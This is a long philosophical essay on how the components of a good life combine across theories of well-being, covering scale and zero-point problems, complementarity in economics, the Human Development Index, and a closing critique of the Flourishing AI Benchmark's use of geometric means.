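For a hedonist, friendship and knowledge matter only as sources of pleasure. Variety benefits a person only by bringing her more pleasure, so a specialised life is as good for her as a varied one if it is equally pleasant. Suppose a woman gets 20 units of pleasure from a day of work, conversation and swimming. If a harmless drug would give her 21 units from a day in bed and never lost its effect, hedonism implies that she would be better off taking it every day.

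The case for variety changes a little if pleasure depends on preference. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, denies that pleasures share a distinctive feeling. On his view, quenching a thirst, listening to music and solving a problem have in common only that the person wants each experience while having it. He calls this theory Preference-Hedonism. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric, and the theory implies that thinking in torment was better for him. It also implies that a woman who prefers the experience of a varied day to that of a day of drugged bliss would be better off with the varied day.

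Hedonists usually assume that the life with the most total pleasure is best, but this doesn't follow from the claim that only pleasure is good for a person. Parfit compares fifty years of extremely high quality with an endless life that is barely worth living and contains a few small pleasures each day. If an excellent year contains 100 units of pleasure and a drab year contains 1, the drab life has the larger total after 5,000 years. Parfit doesn't believe that the drab life would be better.

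Diminishing returns do not help a hedonist who agrees with him. Pleasure is the only component, so applying a rising curve such as the square root to the lifetime total leaves all lives in the same order. Even a curve that approaches a ceiling leaves the drab life slightly ahead. Applying the square root to each year separately makes the problem worse, because an excellent year then counts for 10 and a drab year still counts for 1, so the drab life overtakes after only 500 years. Ranking lives by average pleasure would favour the fifty years, but it would also imply that adding a year at 99 units to a life of 100-unit years makes that life worse.

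Heathwood's *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"* defends adding up the good in a life with an argument about desires, though a hedonist could use the same argument. A life of a hundred years, each about 95 per cent as good as a year in a life of fifty excellent years, seems better than the fifty-year life. Doubling the length again, with the same small loss of quality, seems to improve it further. After 90 such steps, each year is less than 1 per cent as good as at the start. Anyone who still prefers the fifty years has to reject one of the steps or deny that a series of improvements must end in something better.

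The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart accepted a similar conclusion in 1927 and thought people resisted it because they cannot properly imagine enormous lengths of time. But this difficulty also weakens the argument for the conclusion, because the lives in Heathwood's series pass 100,000 years after eleven steps, and our judgements about the remaining steps are no more reliable than our judgement about the drab life.

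### Adding up desires

According to desire theorists, how the parts of a good life fit together depends on what the person living it wants. Parfit distinguishes two versions of this view. On a summative theory, each fulfilled desire gets a positive number and each unfulfilled desire a negative one, in proportion to its strength, and the value of the life is the total. On a global theory, the only preferences that count are those about her whole life, or about some part of it considered as a whole.

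On the summative theory, fulfilled desires are perfect substitutes, since fulfilling two desires of strength 5 always adds as much well-being as fulfilling one of strength 10. The things desired need not be perfect substitutes, because how strongly a person wants something can depend on how much of it she already has. A person with many friends may want another only weakly, in which case friendship has diminishing returns for her.

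It also matters whether long-held desires count for more. According to Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, desire theorists mostly agree that stronger desires count for more, but they disagree about duration. If duration counts, a single ambition held for 40 years counts as much as 40 equally strong wishes held for a year each. If it does not, the ambition counts only a fortieth as much as those wishes combined, which makes a life devoted to one aim look much poorer.

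Parfit's main objection to adding up satisfied desires is a case of addiction. Someone injects you with a drug that makes you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. You have a lifetime's supply, and neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. You would rather not be addicted, but this wish is weaker than the craving. If the craving has a strength of 10 and the wish a strength of 2, the addiction adds 8 units to your total every day. Parfit finds it implausible that the addiction makes your life better.

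A summative theorist might ignore any desire that the person would prefer not to have. Parfit replies that someone in agony would prefer not to want the pain to stop, so ignoring that desire would imply that the agony is not bad for her. The global theory avoids the problem more simply, because you would prefer a life without the addiction even after taking the morning cravings into account.

Heathwood doubts that Parfit's addiction case is possible. In it, you strongly want an injection each morning, know that you are getting it and still want it as it happens, yet you supposedly feel no pleasure. This conflicts with Parfit's view that an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it. If the injection is pleasant, the "addiction" is much like a harmless craving for morning coffee, and it is no longer obvious that satisfying it does you no good. Heathwood also finds the idea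 of a global preference unclear, because you could consider each morning's injection as a whole too.

Heathwood's reply makes the case a weaker objection to adding up desires, but it does not show that desires should be added up. A global theorist can still hold that a person's ranking of whole lives has more authority than the total of her separate desires. On that view, how goods combine depends on how she ranks the whole lives that contain them.

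### People who want a lopsided life

Neither kind of desire theory favours a mixed life by itself, but a global theory does so for people with convex preferences. A person's preferences are convex if, whenever she likes two lives equally, she likes any mixture of them at least as much. For example, if she is indifferent between a life with 2 units of music and 8 of mathematics and a life with 8 of music and 2 of mathematics, she will like a life with 5 of each at least as much as either. Economists often assume that preferences are convex, but some people's are not. A student might long to be either a great violinist or a great mathematician, not mind which, and dread being fairly good at both. On a global theory, the two specialised lives would then be the best ones for her.

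Desires can also make goods complements, even on a summative theory. Suppose a man wants company with a strength of 6, and wants a garden with a strength of 4, but only if he has company to share it with. With both, his total is 10. With company and no garden, it is 6 − 4 = 2. Without company, it is −6 whether or not he has a garden, because the condition on his desire for a garden isn't met. The garden therefore adds 8 to his total if he has company and nothing if he does not.

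Some desires are conditional on their own persistence. A physicist may want to write poetry at 60 only if she still wants to then. If her interest fades after decades of physics, neglecting poetry doesn't frustrate any of her desires, so on a desire theory it may not make her worse off.

The philosopher John Rawls imagined a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. Parfit adds that the man knows he could achieve great results in applied mathematics but still prefers counting. A desire theorist has to accept that counting may be better for him. Parfit notes that Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, avoided such conclusions by holding that a person's good is what he would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason. But this makes a person's good depend on what he has reason to want, not only on what he does want.

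A less drastic restriction would be to count only some kinds of desire. *Which Desires are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2017) distinguishes being genuinely attracted to something from merely being disposed to pursue it, and argues that the difference matters for well-being. This restriction might exclude a workaholic's desire to keep working when nothing about the work appeals to her, but it would still count the desires of a man who loves counting grass.

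A person's desires also depend on which life she leads. A violinist may be glad she specialised, but she might have been glad of a broader life if she had chosen one. Parfit thinks we should compare how strongly she would favour each life while living it. If a billionaire offered Heathwood a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appealed to him now, along with a pill that would make him want them all, he would refuse. But he accepts, as this approach implies, that the new life would be better for him if it fulfilled far more of the desires he would have in it. By the same reasoning, a pill that removed a specialist's interest in everything outside her field could benefit her by leaving her with fewer frustrated desires.

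### Satisfaction and values

Life-satisfaction theories are closely related to the global desire theory, and *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) argues that the two always imply the same thing about how well a life goes. *Can I Get A Little Less Satisfaction, Please?* (Plant, 2020) argues that these are the only theories on which individuals decide what makes their own lives go well. If so, a life is good for anyone who is satisfied with it, whether it is lopsided or mixed.

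Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, describes problems with relying on satisfaction to determine well-being. People can raise their satisfaction by lowering their standards, and the value of a life can change greatly from one moment to the next. A chemist may be satisfied with a life of research on Monday and regret it on Tuesday after a funeral, although her friendships and achievements have not changed, so no fixed function of those goods can represent both assessments. Someone who never assesses her life also seems to have no level of well-being.

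Rawls proposed identifying the life a person would rationally prefer on the whole. On Raibley's reading, he measured her actual life by comparing it with that ideal. Raibley objects that a person's second-best life may not resemble her best one. Suppose the best life for the student who wants to be a great violinist or a great mathematician is (10, 0) and the next best is (0, 10). A mediocre life of (5, 5) has a mix of goods much closer to her ideal than (0, 10) does, so a measure based on resemblance would wrongly rank it above (0, 10).

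On Raibley's values-based theory, a person benefits when she realises her values through her own activity. Her values are the goals, relationships and principles she stably identifies with, and success or failure in each counts in proportion to its importance to her. A person with one overriding value can therefore do well in a specialised life, but if she also values her family and fails them, that failure lowers her well-being.

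Raibley adds that a person's values should fit her basic drives and emotional responses. A scholar who values only work but becomes miserable without company would then have a reason to broaden her life that her values alone don't give her. Someone who was content without company would not have that reason.

### Objective lists

An objective list names the components of a good life without a rule for combining them. Suppose two people accept a list of friendship and knowledge, and compare a life with 2 units of friendship and 9 of knowledge to a life with 5 of each. One adds the amounts and prefers the specialised life by 11 to 10. The other multiplies them and prefers the even life by 25 to 18. They agree about what is good for a person, and both prefer a life with more of both goods, but they can give opposite advice to someone choosing a career.

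Raibley calls both the objective-list theory and hedonism "atomistic", meaning that on these theories a life is better the more good states or episodes it contains. Many list theorists think of their theory that way, but the list does not require it. A list theorist can multiply the amounts of the different goods, rather than add them, and still keep every item on the list.

A match between the list and people's desires would not settle how to balance the goods on it either. Parfit imagines a list theorist who claims that anyone who knew the relevant facts, including facts about what is good for her, would want the things on the list. This claim does not specify how much of each she would want. If two well-informed people wanted them in different proportions, the theorist would still need to decide whether one of them was mistaken.

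### Perfectionism

Perfectionists hold that a person does well by fulfilling her nature. Prinzing, in *Explanatory perfectionism*, argues that this view is best understood as explaining why certain things are good for people, so it can support any of the other theories. If we are fundamentally subjects of experience, fulfilling our nature might consist in having pleasant experiences. If we are fundamentally desirers, it might consist in getting what we want. Prinzing thinks that we are organisms, emotional beings, rational agents and social beings, and infers that health, happiness, success and relationships are all good for us. On this account, perfectionism alone does not determine how goods combine, which depends on the theory it supports.

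Other perfectionists start from human capacities. In *Perfection and Success*, von Kriegstein describes three parts of such a theory: the principle that developing and exercising central human capacities is good for a person, an account of which capacities are central, and an account of what developing and exercising them involves. Hurka, for example, derives the value of knowledge from our capacity for theoretical reasoning, and Gwen Bradford derives the value of achievement from practical reasoning and the will. Together these parts produce a list of goods, but none of them determines whether a highly developed mind makes up for a neglected body. A perfectionist who wants the theory to favor a balanced life therefore needs a further claim about proportion, such as Hurka's.

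If only the exercise of capacities counts, a specialist's failure does not in itself reduce her well-being. Suppose misleading evidence leads a biologist to spend 40 years reasoning superbly about a false hypothesis. Von Kriegstein points out that she has exercised her mind as fully as a luckier rival. If capacities are all that count, a person could also devote her whole life to one risky project without the risk counting against that choice. He finds this highly counterintuitive because most people think success matters.

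### Aristotle's highest good

Aristotelian perfectionists inherit a dispute over whether the best human life centres on one activity or many. In Book I of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle defines the human good as activity in accordance with virtue, and, if there are several virtues, "in accordance with the best and most complete". Most of the work then discusses courage, justice, generosity and friendship. In Book X, however, he identifies complete happiness with contemplation and ranks the life of practical virtue second. By contemplation he means the active reflection of someone who already understands the first principles of reality. Sihvola, in *Why Does Contemplation Not Fit Well into Aristotle's Eudaimonia?*, calls the apparent conflict one of the most notorious problems in interpreting the work.

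Hardie (1965), in *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics*, introduced the terms in which scholars still discuss Aristotle's account of the final good. A dominant end is a single aim that a person puts above everything else, as the novelist Henry James did with his art. An inclusive end is a plan for achieving all of one's main aims as fully and harmoniously as possible. Hardie thinks that Aristotle confused the two. He finds hints of an inclusive end in Book I, where Aristotle calls happiness the most desirable thing "without being counted as one good thing among others". Aristotle adds that if happiness were one good among others, even a tiny extra good would make it more desirable. But Hardie concludes that Aristotle's explicit view makes philosophy the dominant end, and that philosophy is not worth losing all one's other aims.

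Ackrill (1980), in *Aristotle on Eudaimonia*, reads Book I as a consistent defence of the inclusive view. Aristotle says that we pursue some things, such as virtue, both for themselves and for the sake of happiness. Ackrill explains this by treating them as parts of happiness, as putting is part of playing golf. On this reading, happiness is the most final end because it includes all the others, and we could not pursue it for the sake of anything further. The reading explains the remark about extra goods well but leaves Book X hard to explain, and Ackrill thought that Aristotle never told us how to combine the two ideas.

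Aristotle's requirement that happiness be self-sufficient can support either the inclusive view of happiness or one centred on contemplation. Lesley Brown (2022), in *Self-sufficiency in Aristotle*, notes that Aristotle explains self-sufficiency differently in two places. In Book I of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, it means having enough for a life shared with family, friends and fellow citizens, which suits the inclusive view. In Book X, contemplation is the most self-sufficient activity because a wise person can do it even when alone.

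*From the Dilemmatic Problem to the Conjunctive Problem of Happiness* sorts later interpretations into three groups:

- Monists hold that happiness is contemplation alone, and that ethical activity belongs in a happy life because it is for the sake of contemplation.
- Pluralists hold that ethical activity and contemplation are both parts of happiness.
- Relativists hold that there are two kinds of happiness, one for people in a position to contemplate and a lesser one for everyone else.

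One difficulty for the relativist reading is that Aristotle refers back from Book X to Book I as if he were still discussing the same thing. In a joint publication with David Charles, Dominic Scott takes the relativist side and distinguishes a primary and a secondary kind of happiness. Charles defends a different reading, which does not fit neatly into any of the three groups. He thinks contemplation is the central case of well-being, and that ethical activity counts because it is analogous to contemplation.

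On the monist reading, Aristotle's theory resembles hedonism, with contemplation in place of pleasure. A person should specialise in contemplation as far as her circumstances allow, and other activities have value through their relation to it. Some monists think courage and justice only make time for contemplation, which implies that she could in principle do without them. Others think these virtues matter because they approximate contemplation, so they keep some of their value even when they produce no more of it.

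The pluralist reading rules out a life of pure contemplation as the complete human good, but it does not determine how much of one good makup for less of another. Even if the human good is an inclusive end that contains every important activity, a life with much philosophy and little friendship could be better or worse than a life with a moderate amount of each. Hardie allows dominant interests within an inclusive end, so even a pluralist could recommend considerable specialisation.

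### Hybrid theories

Most hybrid theories define well-being so that a person's enjoyment of an activity and the activity's objective worth are complements, although a hybrid theorist could instead add the two.

Parfit explains why hedonists might overlook the composite view. They ask whether knowledge would be good for someone who took no pleasure in it and had no wish for it to continue. They answer no and conclude that all the value lies in the pleasure. This follows only if the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts, which a believer in complements denies. If pleasure and knowledge are valuable only together, removing either one removes all the value.

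Enjoyment and worth can be complements without different worthwhile activities being complements. Suppose a mathematician gets 3 units of enjoyment from each hour of mathematics and 2 from each hour with friends, and both activities have a worth of 3. If we multiply enjoyment by worth for each hour, ten hours of mathematics score 90, while five hours of each activity score 75. By this measure, she should spend all her time on mathematics unless her enjoyment of it fades. A hybrid theorist who thinks she also needs friendship has to add that requirement separately, perhaps by requiring enjoyment of several kinds of good.

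### Is any structure common ground?

The theories disagree even about whether more of a good thing, with everything else unchanged, can make a life worse. For a hedonist, more pleasure never does. But a global desire theorist has to say that extra fame would be bad for someone who prefers a life with moderate fame to the same life with great fame.

Most of the theories recommend a mixed life to most people, because variety usually brings more pleasure, people usually want several things, and human nature includes several capacities. This agreement depends largely on such facts about people and would not hold if they changed. According to hedonism and every desire theory, someone who never tired of one pursuit and wanted nothing else could do very well. Whether an objective-list theorist or a perfectionist should agree depends on how goods combine, which neither the list nor the appeal to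 human nature specifies. No theory in the table implies that an even spread of goods is valuable in itself.

| Theory | What follows | What it leaves open | A specialised life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Pleasure is the only component, and other goods are means to it | Whether to add up pleasure over a lifetime | As good as it is pleasant |
| Desire theory, summative | Fulfilled desires add up by strength | How well one desired thing replaces another | Good if it fulfils strong desires and frustrates few |
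| Desire theory, global | Goods combine as the person's preferences over whole lives combine them | Whether those preferences favour a mixture | Best for someone who prefers it to the alternatives |
| Life satisfaction | The person's own assessment determines how well her life goes | Which standards she uses | Good for as long as she is satisfied with it |
| Value fulfilment | Success counts by the importance of each value to her | How many values she has | Good if her values are narrow and suit her needs |
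| Objective list | Each item on the list is a component | Every question about how the items combine | Depends on the welfare function added to the list |
| Perfectionism, contemplative | One activity ranks above all others | How other activities contribute | Best, if the speciality is contemplation |
| Perfectionism, all capacities | Developing each central capacity is good | Whether one capacity can make up for another | Lacks something, but may be the best available |
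| Hybrid, each part needing the other | Enjoyment and worth are complements | How different enjoyed goods combine | Good if the pursuit is worthwhile and she enjoys it |

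## How units and zero points affect the answer

Someone who accepts a list of goods but no rule for combining them might look for the rule by asking whether the goods are complements. She might ask, for example, whether a unit of knowledge adds more to a happy life than to an unhappy one. The answer can depend on the scale she uses for well-being, and her ranking of lives does not determine which scale to use.

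The function −1/(xy), like log₂ x + log₂ y, ranks all lives that contain some of both goods in the same order as xy. Its scores are negative but still rise as lives get better. The table gives the gain from raising x from 2 units to 4.

| Scale for well-being | Gain with 2 units of y | Gain with 8 units of y | Effect of y on the worth of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| xy | 4 | 16 | Raises it |
| log₂ x + log₂ y | 1 | 1 | None |
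| −1/(xy) | 0.125 | 0.031 | Lowers it |

Three people who each used a different one of these scales would agree about which of any two lives is better, but only the first would call the goods complements.

Economists met this problem in the theory of consumer choice. Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value*, derived it from the chain rule. Let W_x and W_y be the marginal values of two goods, and W_xy the rate at which the marginal value of x rises with y. If we replace W with f(W), where f is any increasing function, that rate becomes

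f′(W)·W_xy + f″(W)·W_x·W_y.

The first term has the same sign as W_xy, but the second can have either sign and any size, depending on how f curves. If W = xy and f is the natural logarithm, the two terms are 1/(xy) and −1/(xy), which cancel. Hicks and Allen concluded that the old definition of complementary goods was "indefinite".

*Direct Complementarity* (Weinstein 2020) points out an exception. If either good has a marginal value of zero, the second term is zero and the sign no longer depends on the scale. A radical hybrid theorist can therefore say on any scale that pleasure is worthless without knowledge. A moderate one, who says only that knowledge makes pleasure worth more, needs a scale on which the sizes of gains are meaningful.

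If gains in well-being do have sizes, the only changes of scale left are like the change from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Then f is a straight line, f″ is zero, and the marginal-value test has a definite answer. Gambles are one way to look for such a scale. Suppose one coin toss will give a person either (8, 8) or (2, 2), and another will give her either (8, 2) or (2, 8). On the product scale, the first gamble has an expected value of 34 and the second 16. On the logarithmic scale both have an expected value of 4, and on the third scale the second gamble is better. Her choice would therefore indicate her scale, if she should maximize expected well-being. But someone who accepts the product scale could still turn down the first gamble because she dislikes the risk of ending up with little of everything.

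### Changing the scale of one good

Whether a good has diminishing returns depends on how we measure its quantity. If x units of knowledge have value √x, we can instead measure knowledge by s = √x, and each unit of s then adds the same value. So the claim that pleasure has diminishing value is meaningful only if we can measure pleasure without already judging how good it is, which Woodard found hard to do.

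Hurka's indifference graphs have the same weakness. The curves for √x + √y bulge towards the origin, but they become straight lines if we relabel the axes with the square roots of the amounts. Balance is even more sensitive to the choice of scale. If we halve the unit of knowledge, a life with 5 units each of friendship and knowledge becomes a life with 5 and 10, which scores as lopsided under a formula that penalizes the gap. We therefore have to decide how much knowledge matches a given amount of friendship before we can call a life balanced.

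Changing the scale used to measure a good does not change which life is best. For example, let a life's value be √x + √y, with the budget x + y = 10. If s = √x and t = √y, the value becomes s + t and the budget becomes s² + t² = 10, an arc instead of a straight line. The best point on the arc is still the life with 5 units of each original good. The best way to divide ten hours depends only on how lives rank and which lives are possible, and no change of scale affects either.

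### When a ranking can be written as a sum

Changing the units or zero points also doesn't affect separability, if we define it in terms of the ranking. A ranking is separable if, whenever two lives have the same amounts of some goods, those shared amounts don't affect which life is better.

Suppose well-being is the total of three goods minus half the gap between the largest amount and the smallest. One life has 5 units each of friendship and knowledge, and another has 4 of friendship and 7 of knowledge. If both lives have 5 units of pleasure, the first is better, by 15 to 14.5. If both have 10, the second is better, by 18 to 17.5. Changing the amount of pleasure reverses the order even though both lives have the same amount, so this ranking is not separable.

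The theory of additive conjoint measurement gives conditions under which someone's ranking of lives can be written as a sum. The economist Gérard Debreu proved a version of the result in 1960, and Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky gave a more general treatment in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). With at least three goods that matter, the main conditions are roughly these:

- She can rank any two lives, and her rankings are consistent with one another.
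- The ranking is separable.
- Amounts vary finely enough for a change in one good to offset a change in another.
- No gain is infinitely more important than another, which excludes the strong version of Mill's higher pleasures.

If these conditions hold, each good has a scale such that one life is better than another whenever its total across the scales is higher. The scales are fixed except for the zero point of each and the unit they all share.

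With two goods, separability is not enough to show that a ranking can be expressed as a sum, because any ranking on which more of each good is always better is separable. Suppose the value of a life with amounts x and y of the two goods is W = x + y − ½|x − y|. The lives (1, 7) and (4, 2) both score 5, while (4, 10) and (5, 7) both score 11. If each good made its own contribution on some scale, we could add these two equations and cancel what appears on both sides, and (1, 10) would have to be as good as (5, 2). But (1, 10) scores 6.5 and (5, 2) scores 5.5, so no choice of scales can turn this penalty for imbalance into a sum with diminishing returns. In principle, this test distinguishes imbalance penalties from diminishing returns, which people confuse in ordinary judgements about mixed lives, though few people could say with confidence that two such lives are equally good.

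People can agree on a ranking that meets the conditions and still disagree about how much better one life is than another. For example, someone who measures well-being by the product of the components can accept that the sum of their logarithms ranks lives correctly but think it misrepresents the size of the differences between them.

### Rival definitions of complementarity

Weinstein traces the marginal-value test back at least to Auspitz and Lieben in 1889, and says Slutsky had noticed by 1915 that it depends on scale. Chambers and Echenique list several economists who later rejected the test, and cite Paul Samuelson's 1974 survey, *Complementarity*, as a summary of the debate. Most of the critics looked for a definition based on what people choose.

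In *Complementarity and Demand Theory*, Lenfant (2006) describes complementarity as one of the most debated concepts of the 1930s. Economists could not assume that if x is a substitute for y, then y is a substitute for x. In *A Complement to Pearce on Complements*, Simmons (1984) jokes that there are almost as many measures of complementarity as economists working on demand, or perhaps more, since Hicks, Samuelson and Pearce each had several.

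Definitions based on choice can give different answers for the same person. Suppose she ranks combinations of friendship (x) and knowledge (y) by W = xy, and has 10 units of effort to divide between them. At first each unit of either good takes one unit of effort, so she chooses (5, 5). Then the effort needed for each unit of friendship rises to 4.

| Test | What happens | Verdict on friendship and knowledge |
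|---|---|---|
| Marginal value, on the scale xy | More knowledge makes friendship worth more | Complements |
| Change in cost, same budget | She moves to (1.25, 5) | Unrelated |
| Change in cost, with enough extra effort to keep her equally well off | She moves to (2.5, 10) | Substitutes |

The last test is now the standard one in economics. Two goods can never be complements under this test if they are the only goods, because a person who cuts back on one must have more of the other to stay as well off.

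With three goods, the test can give strange results. In Samuelson's example of coffee, tea and sugar, sugar seems to go with both drinks. But if it matters more to coffee, a rise in its price can move people from coffee to tea, and sugar and tea then count as substitutes. Weinstein shows that redefining a third good can even change whether the other two count as substitutes or complements. In his example, an investor chooses among three assets, two of which are substitutes. If a fund that mixes all three replaces the third asset, the first two may become complements, although the investor can still buy the same portfolios at the same prices.

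These tests suit someone predicting what a shopper will buy. But a philosopher who claims that knowledge makes pleasure more valuable is making a claim about the size of benefits. Replacing the marginal-value test with one of these tests would change her claim, so she has to defend a scale for measuring benefit.

### Can a philosopher stipulate the scale?

Philosophers often stipulate a scale in their thought experiments. In *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (2003), Roger Crisp compares two outcomes for two groups. In the first, both groups have a well-being of 50. In the second, one group has 10 and the other has 90. Crisp stipulates that the step from 10 to 50 is as large as the step from 50 to 90, so the average is the same in both outcomes. He expects readers to prefer the equal outcome, a preference that utilitarians cannot explain because they care only about the total.

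Daniel Wodak objects in *What If Well-Being Measurements Are Non-Linear?* (2019) that readers may not take the numbers as Crisp intended. If a reader takes the amounts of well-being to be the square roots of the numbers, about 3.2, 7.1 and 9.5, the equal outcome totals 14.1 and the unequal one 12.6, so a utilitarian would also choose equality. Wodak cites research on perception in which people's ratings of loudness, for example, rise with the logarithm of the physical intensity. He thinks reports of well-being may compress a vast range in the same way, and that people may carry the habit into thought experiments without noticing.

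Larroulet Philippi (2023), in *Well-Being Measurements and the Linearity Assumption*, agrees that we have no good reason to think well-being questionnaires are linear, but denies that this is a problem for Crisp. Crisp stipulated amounts of well-being itself, so facts about questionnaires can't make his stipulation false. Readers might still fail to imagine what he stipulated, but Larroulet Philippi thinks the research on perception gives little reason to expect this. That research relates ratings to physical quantities, whereas well-being questionnaires relate ratings to experience. Some of it also finds that ratings are linear when people have fewer than ten options, and most well-being scales have eleven or fewer.

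The comparison with loudness is also awkward for Wodak. On a logarithmic scale, each step in the rating stands for a larger change than the step before. A reader who treated Crisp's numbers that way would think the step from 50 to 90 was larger than the step from 10 to 50. A utilitarian would then favour the unequal outcome, which would make the preference for equality even harder to explain.

Larroulet Philippi's defence of stipulation is convincing for well-being as a whole but less helpful for its components. If a philosopher stipulates that two people each have 5 units of friendship, she still has to explain what makes two units equal. If she answers that they add equal amounts of well-being, she has ruled out diminishing returns by definition.

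The dispute also concerns what researchers can infer from questionnaires. Daniel Kahneman compared patients' minute-by-minute ratings of pain during colonoscopies with their later judgements of the whole procedure. In Wodak's example, one patient's pain peaks at 8 and totals 68.1, while another's peaks at 9 but totals only 27.2. If the second patient remembers the procedure as worse, Kahneman would say the peak has biased her memory. Wodak thinks this assumes that the steps on the pain scale are equal. Larroulet Philippi replies that even if the step from 8 to 9 were ten times as large as the others, the second patient's total would rise only to 36.2. Researchers can often compare totals and averages as long as the steps are not wildly unequal. Diminishing returns are harder to establish, because a claim about them is directly about the relative sizes of the steps.

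### Goods that resist precise comparison

A more radical view is that there may be no precise scale to find. James Griffin held in *Well-Being* (1986) that some values are only roughly equal. Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that two things can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equally good, a relation she calls being "on a par".

The main argument for such views relies on a small improvement to one of two lives. Suppose one life is rich in friendship and the other in knowledge, and neither seems better. If they were equally good, adding one pleasant afternoon to the first would make it better than the second, but many people find the choice no clearer than before.

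One way to model this is to let the weights vary within a range. Suppose well-being is x + wy, where any w from 0.5 to 1 is acceptable, and one life is better than another only if it scores higher for every acceptable w. When w is 0.5, (5, 5) scores 7.5 and (3, 8) scores 7, but when w is 1, they score 10 and 11, so neither life is better. This remains true if the first life improves slightly to (5.1, 5). The model can still rank some lives, since (6, 9) is better than both. It fits Griffin's rough equality more closely than Chang's view, because she thinks that parity is a relation in its own right and not just a gap in our standards.

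A defender of precision can reply that one life is better but we don't know which. This is hard to believe for friendship and knowledge, because it is unclear what else we would need to learn. If some lives are on a par, the first condition for writing a ranking as a sum fails, and there may be only a rough answer to whether an extra unit of one good adds more than before.

### The Human Development Index

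People who build an index must choose its scale. The United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index combines life expectancy, schooling and income per person, each converted to a number between 0 and 1. Until 2010 the index was the arithmetic mean of the three numbers, and since then it has been their geometric mean, the cube root of their product (Anand 2018, *Recasting Human Development Measures*). The change was meant to make the three dimensions less substitutable, according to *An Oddity in the Human Development Index* (Urzúa and Vilbert 2024).

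Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, objects that the new formula greatly reduces the weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones, and values extra schooling at many times its economic return. The old formula took the arithmetic mean of the scores for life expectancy, schooling and income, so a gain of 0.01 in the life expectancy score made up for a loss of 0.01 in the income score. The new formula takes the geometric mean, so equal percentage changes offset each other. In a country that scores 0.6 for life expectancy and 0.2 for income, a gain of 0.01 in the life expectancy score now makes up for a loss of only 0.0033 in the income score. In a country that scores 0.9 on everything, the two scores still trade one for one.

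This is hard to accept as a policy, because it places a low value on longer lives in countries where people die young and are even further behind in income. VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* notes that the reports on the index had never explicitly discussed the income value they implicitly gave to a year of life. Anyone who multiplies health by knowledge must likewise say that better health adds less to the life of someone who knows little, and Ravallion's objection is a reason to check whether they believe this.

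The change also caused a dispute about Africa. In *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, published by New York University's Development Research Institute (NYU DRI), a defender of the index rejected the claim that it was biased against the continent by design. A critic replied in NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) that even with the same data, switching to the geometric mean considerably lowers the scores of countries that already scored low, many of them in sub-Saharan Africa. The fall comes from unevenness among a country's component scores, since a country with 0.3 on everything scores 0.3 under either formula. But a given gap lowers the result more when the scores are close to zero. Adding 0.3 to each score in the example above gives 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and the new formula then lowers the result by 3 per cent instead of 10.

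Ravallion's preferred alternative is one of a family of indices by Satya Chakravarty. Zambrano (2017), in *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, replies that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs but that the Human Development Index ranks countries more sensibly. He traces both faults to particular assumptions and shows how to build an index without them. If he is right, judging a formula only by its trade-offs, or only by its rankings, can lead to the wrong choice.

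The two kinds of mean are also sensitive to different changes of scale. Suppose people in country A live 75 years and have 5 years of schooling, while people in country B live 50 years and have 8 years of schooling. The table combines each country's raw figures.

| How we measure life expectancy | Arithmetic mean (A, B) | Geometric mean (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 40, 29 | 19.4, 20 |
| Decades | 6.25, 6.5 | 6.1, 6.3 |
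| Years above 20 | 30, 19 | 16.6, 15.5 |

Measuring life expectancy in decades instead of years reverses the two countries' order under the arithmetic mean. The order stays the same under the geometric mean, because the change divides both countries' products by the same number. Counting life expectancy from 20 years instead of from zero subtracts the same amount from both countries' totals, so their order under the arithmetic mean doesn't change, but their order under the geometric mean reverses. The Human Development Index counts life expectancy from 20 years, so its ranking of countries depends partly on that choice.

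The right zero point for a component of a good life is often unclear. Pleasure has a natural zero, where experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. It is harder to say what would count as no knowledge or no achievement, but anyone who multiplies these goods has to decide. Someone who adds them avoids that problem but has to choose their relative weights. Taking the minimum or penalizing imbalance requires both matching zeros and matching units, because these methods compare the amounts directly.

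### The Flourishing AI Benchmark

The Flourishing AI Benchmark, introduced in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025), uses the geometric mean for a similar reason. The technology company Gloo directed the project, which put 1,229 questions to 28 language models. The benchmark has seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Some questions had a correct answer, while others asked for advice, which other language models scored against a rubric. Each dimension's score is the geometric mean of three parts: factual accuracy, the quality of advice on that dimension, and how well advice on other topics supports it. The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores.

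OpenAI's o3 came first with 72 out of 100, although it scored only 43 for faith. No model reached 90, a target that Hilliard and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. The 28 models averaged 81 for finances and 35 for faith.

Using the geometric mean instead of the arithmetic mean makes it only a little harder for strength in one area to mask weakness in another, despite the claim that it prevents this. Suppose a model scores 90 in six dimensions and 30 in the seventh. Its arithmetic mean is 81.4 and its geometric mean is 76.9, the same as for a model that scores 76.9 in every dimension. The weak dimension therefore lowers the score by only 4.5 points more than under simple averaging. The harmonic mean, a member of the constant-elasticity family that penalizes low scores more heavily, would give the model 70, and the minimum would give it 30. For o3, the arithmetic mean of the published scores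 is 73.4, less than two points above its official result.

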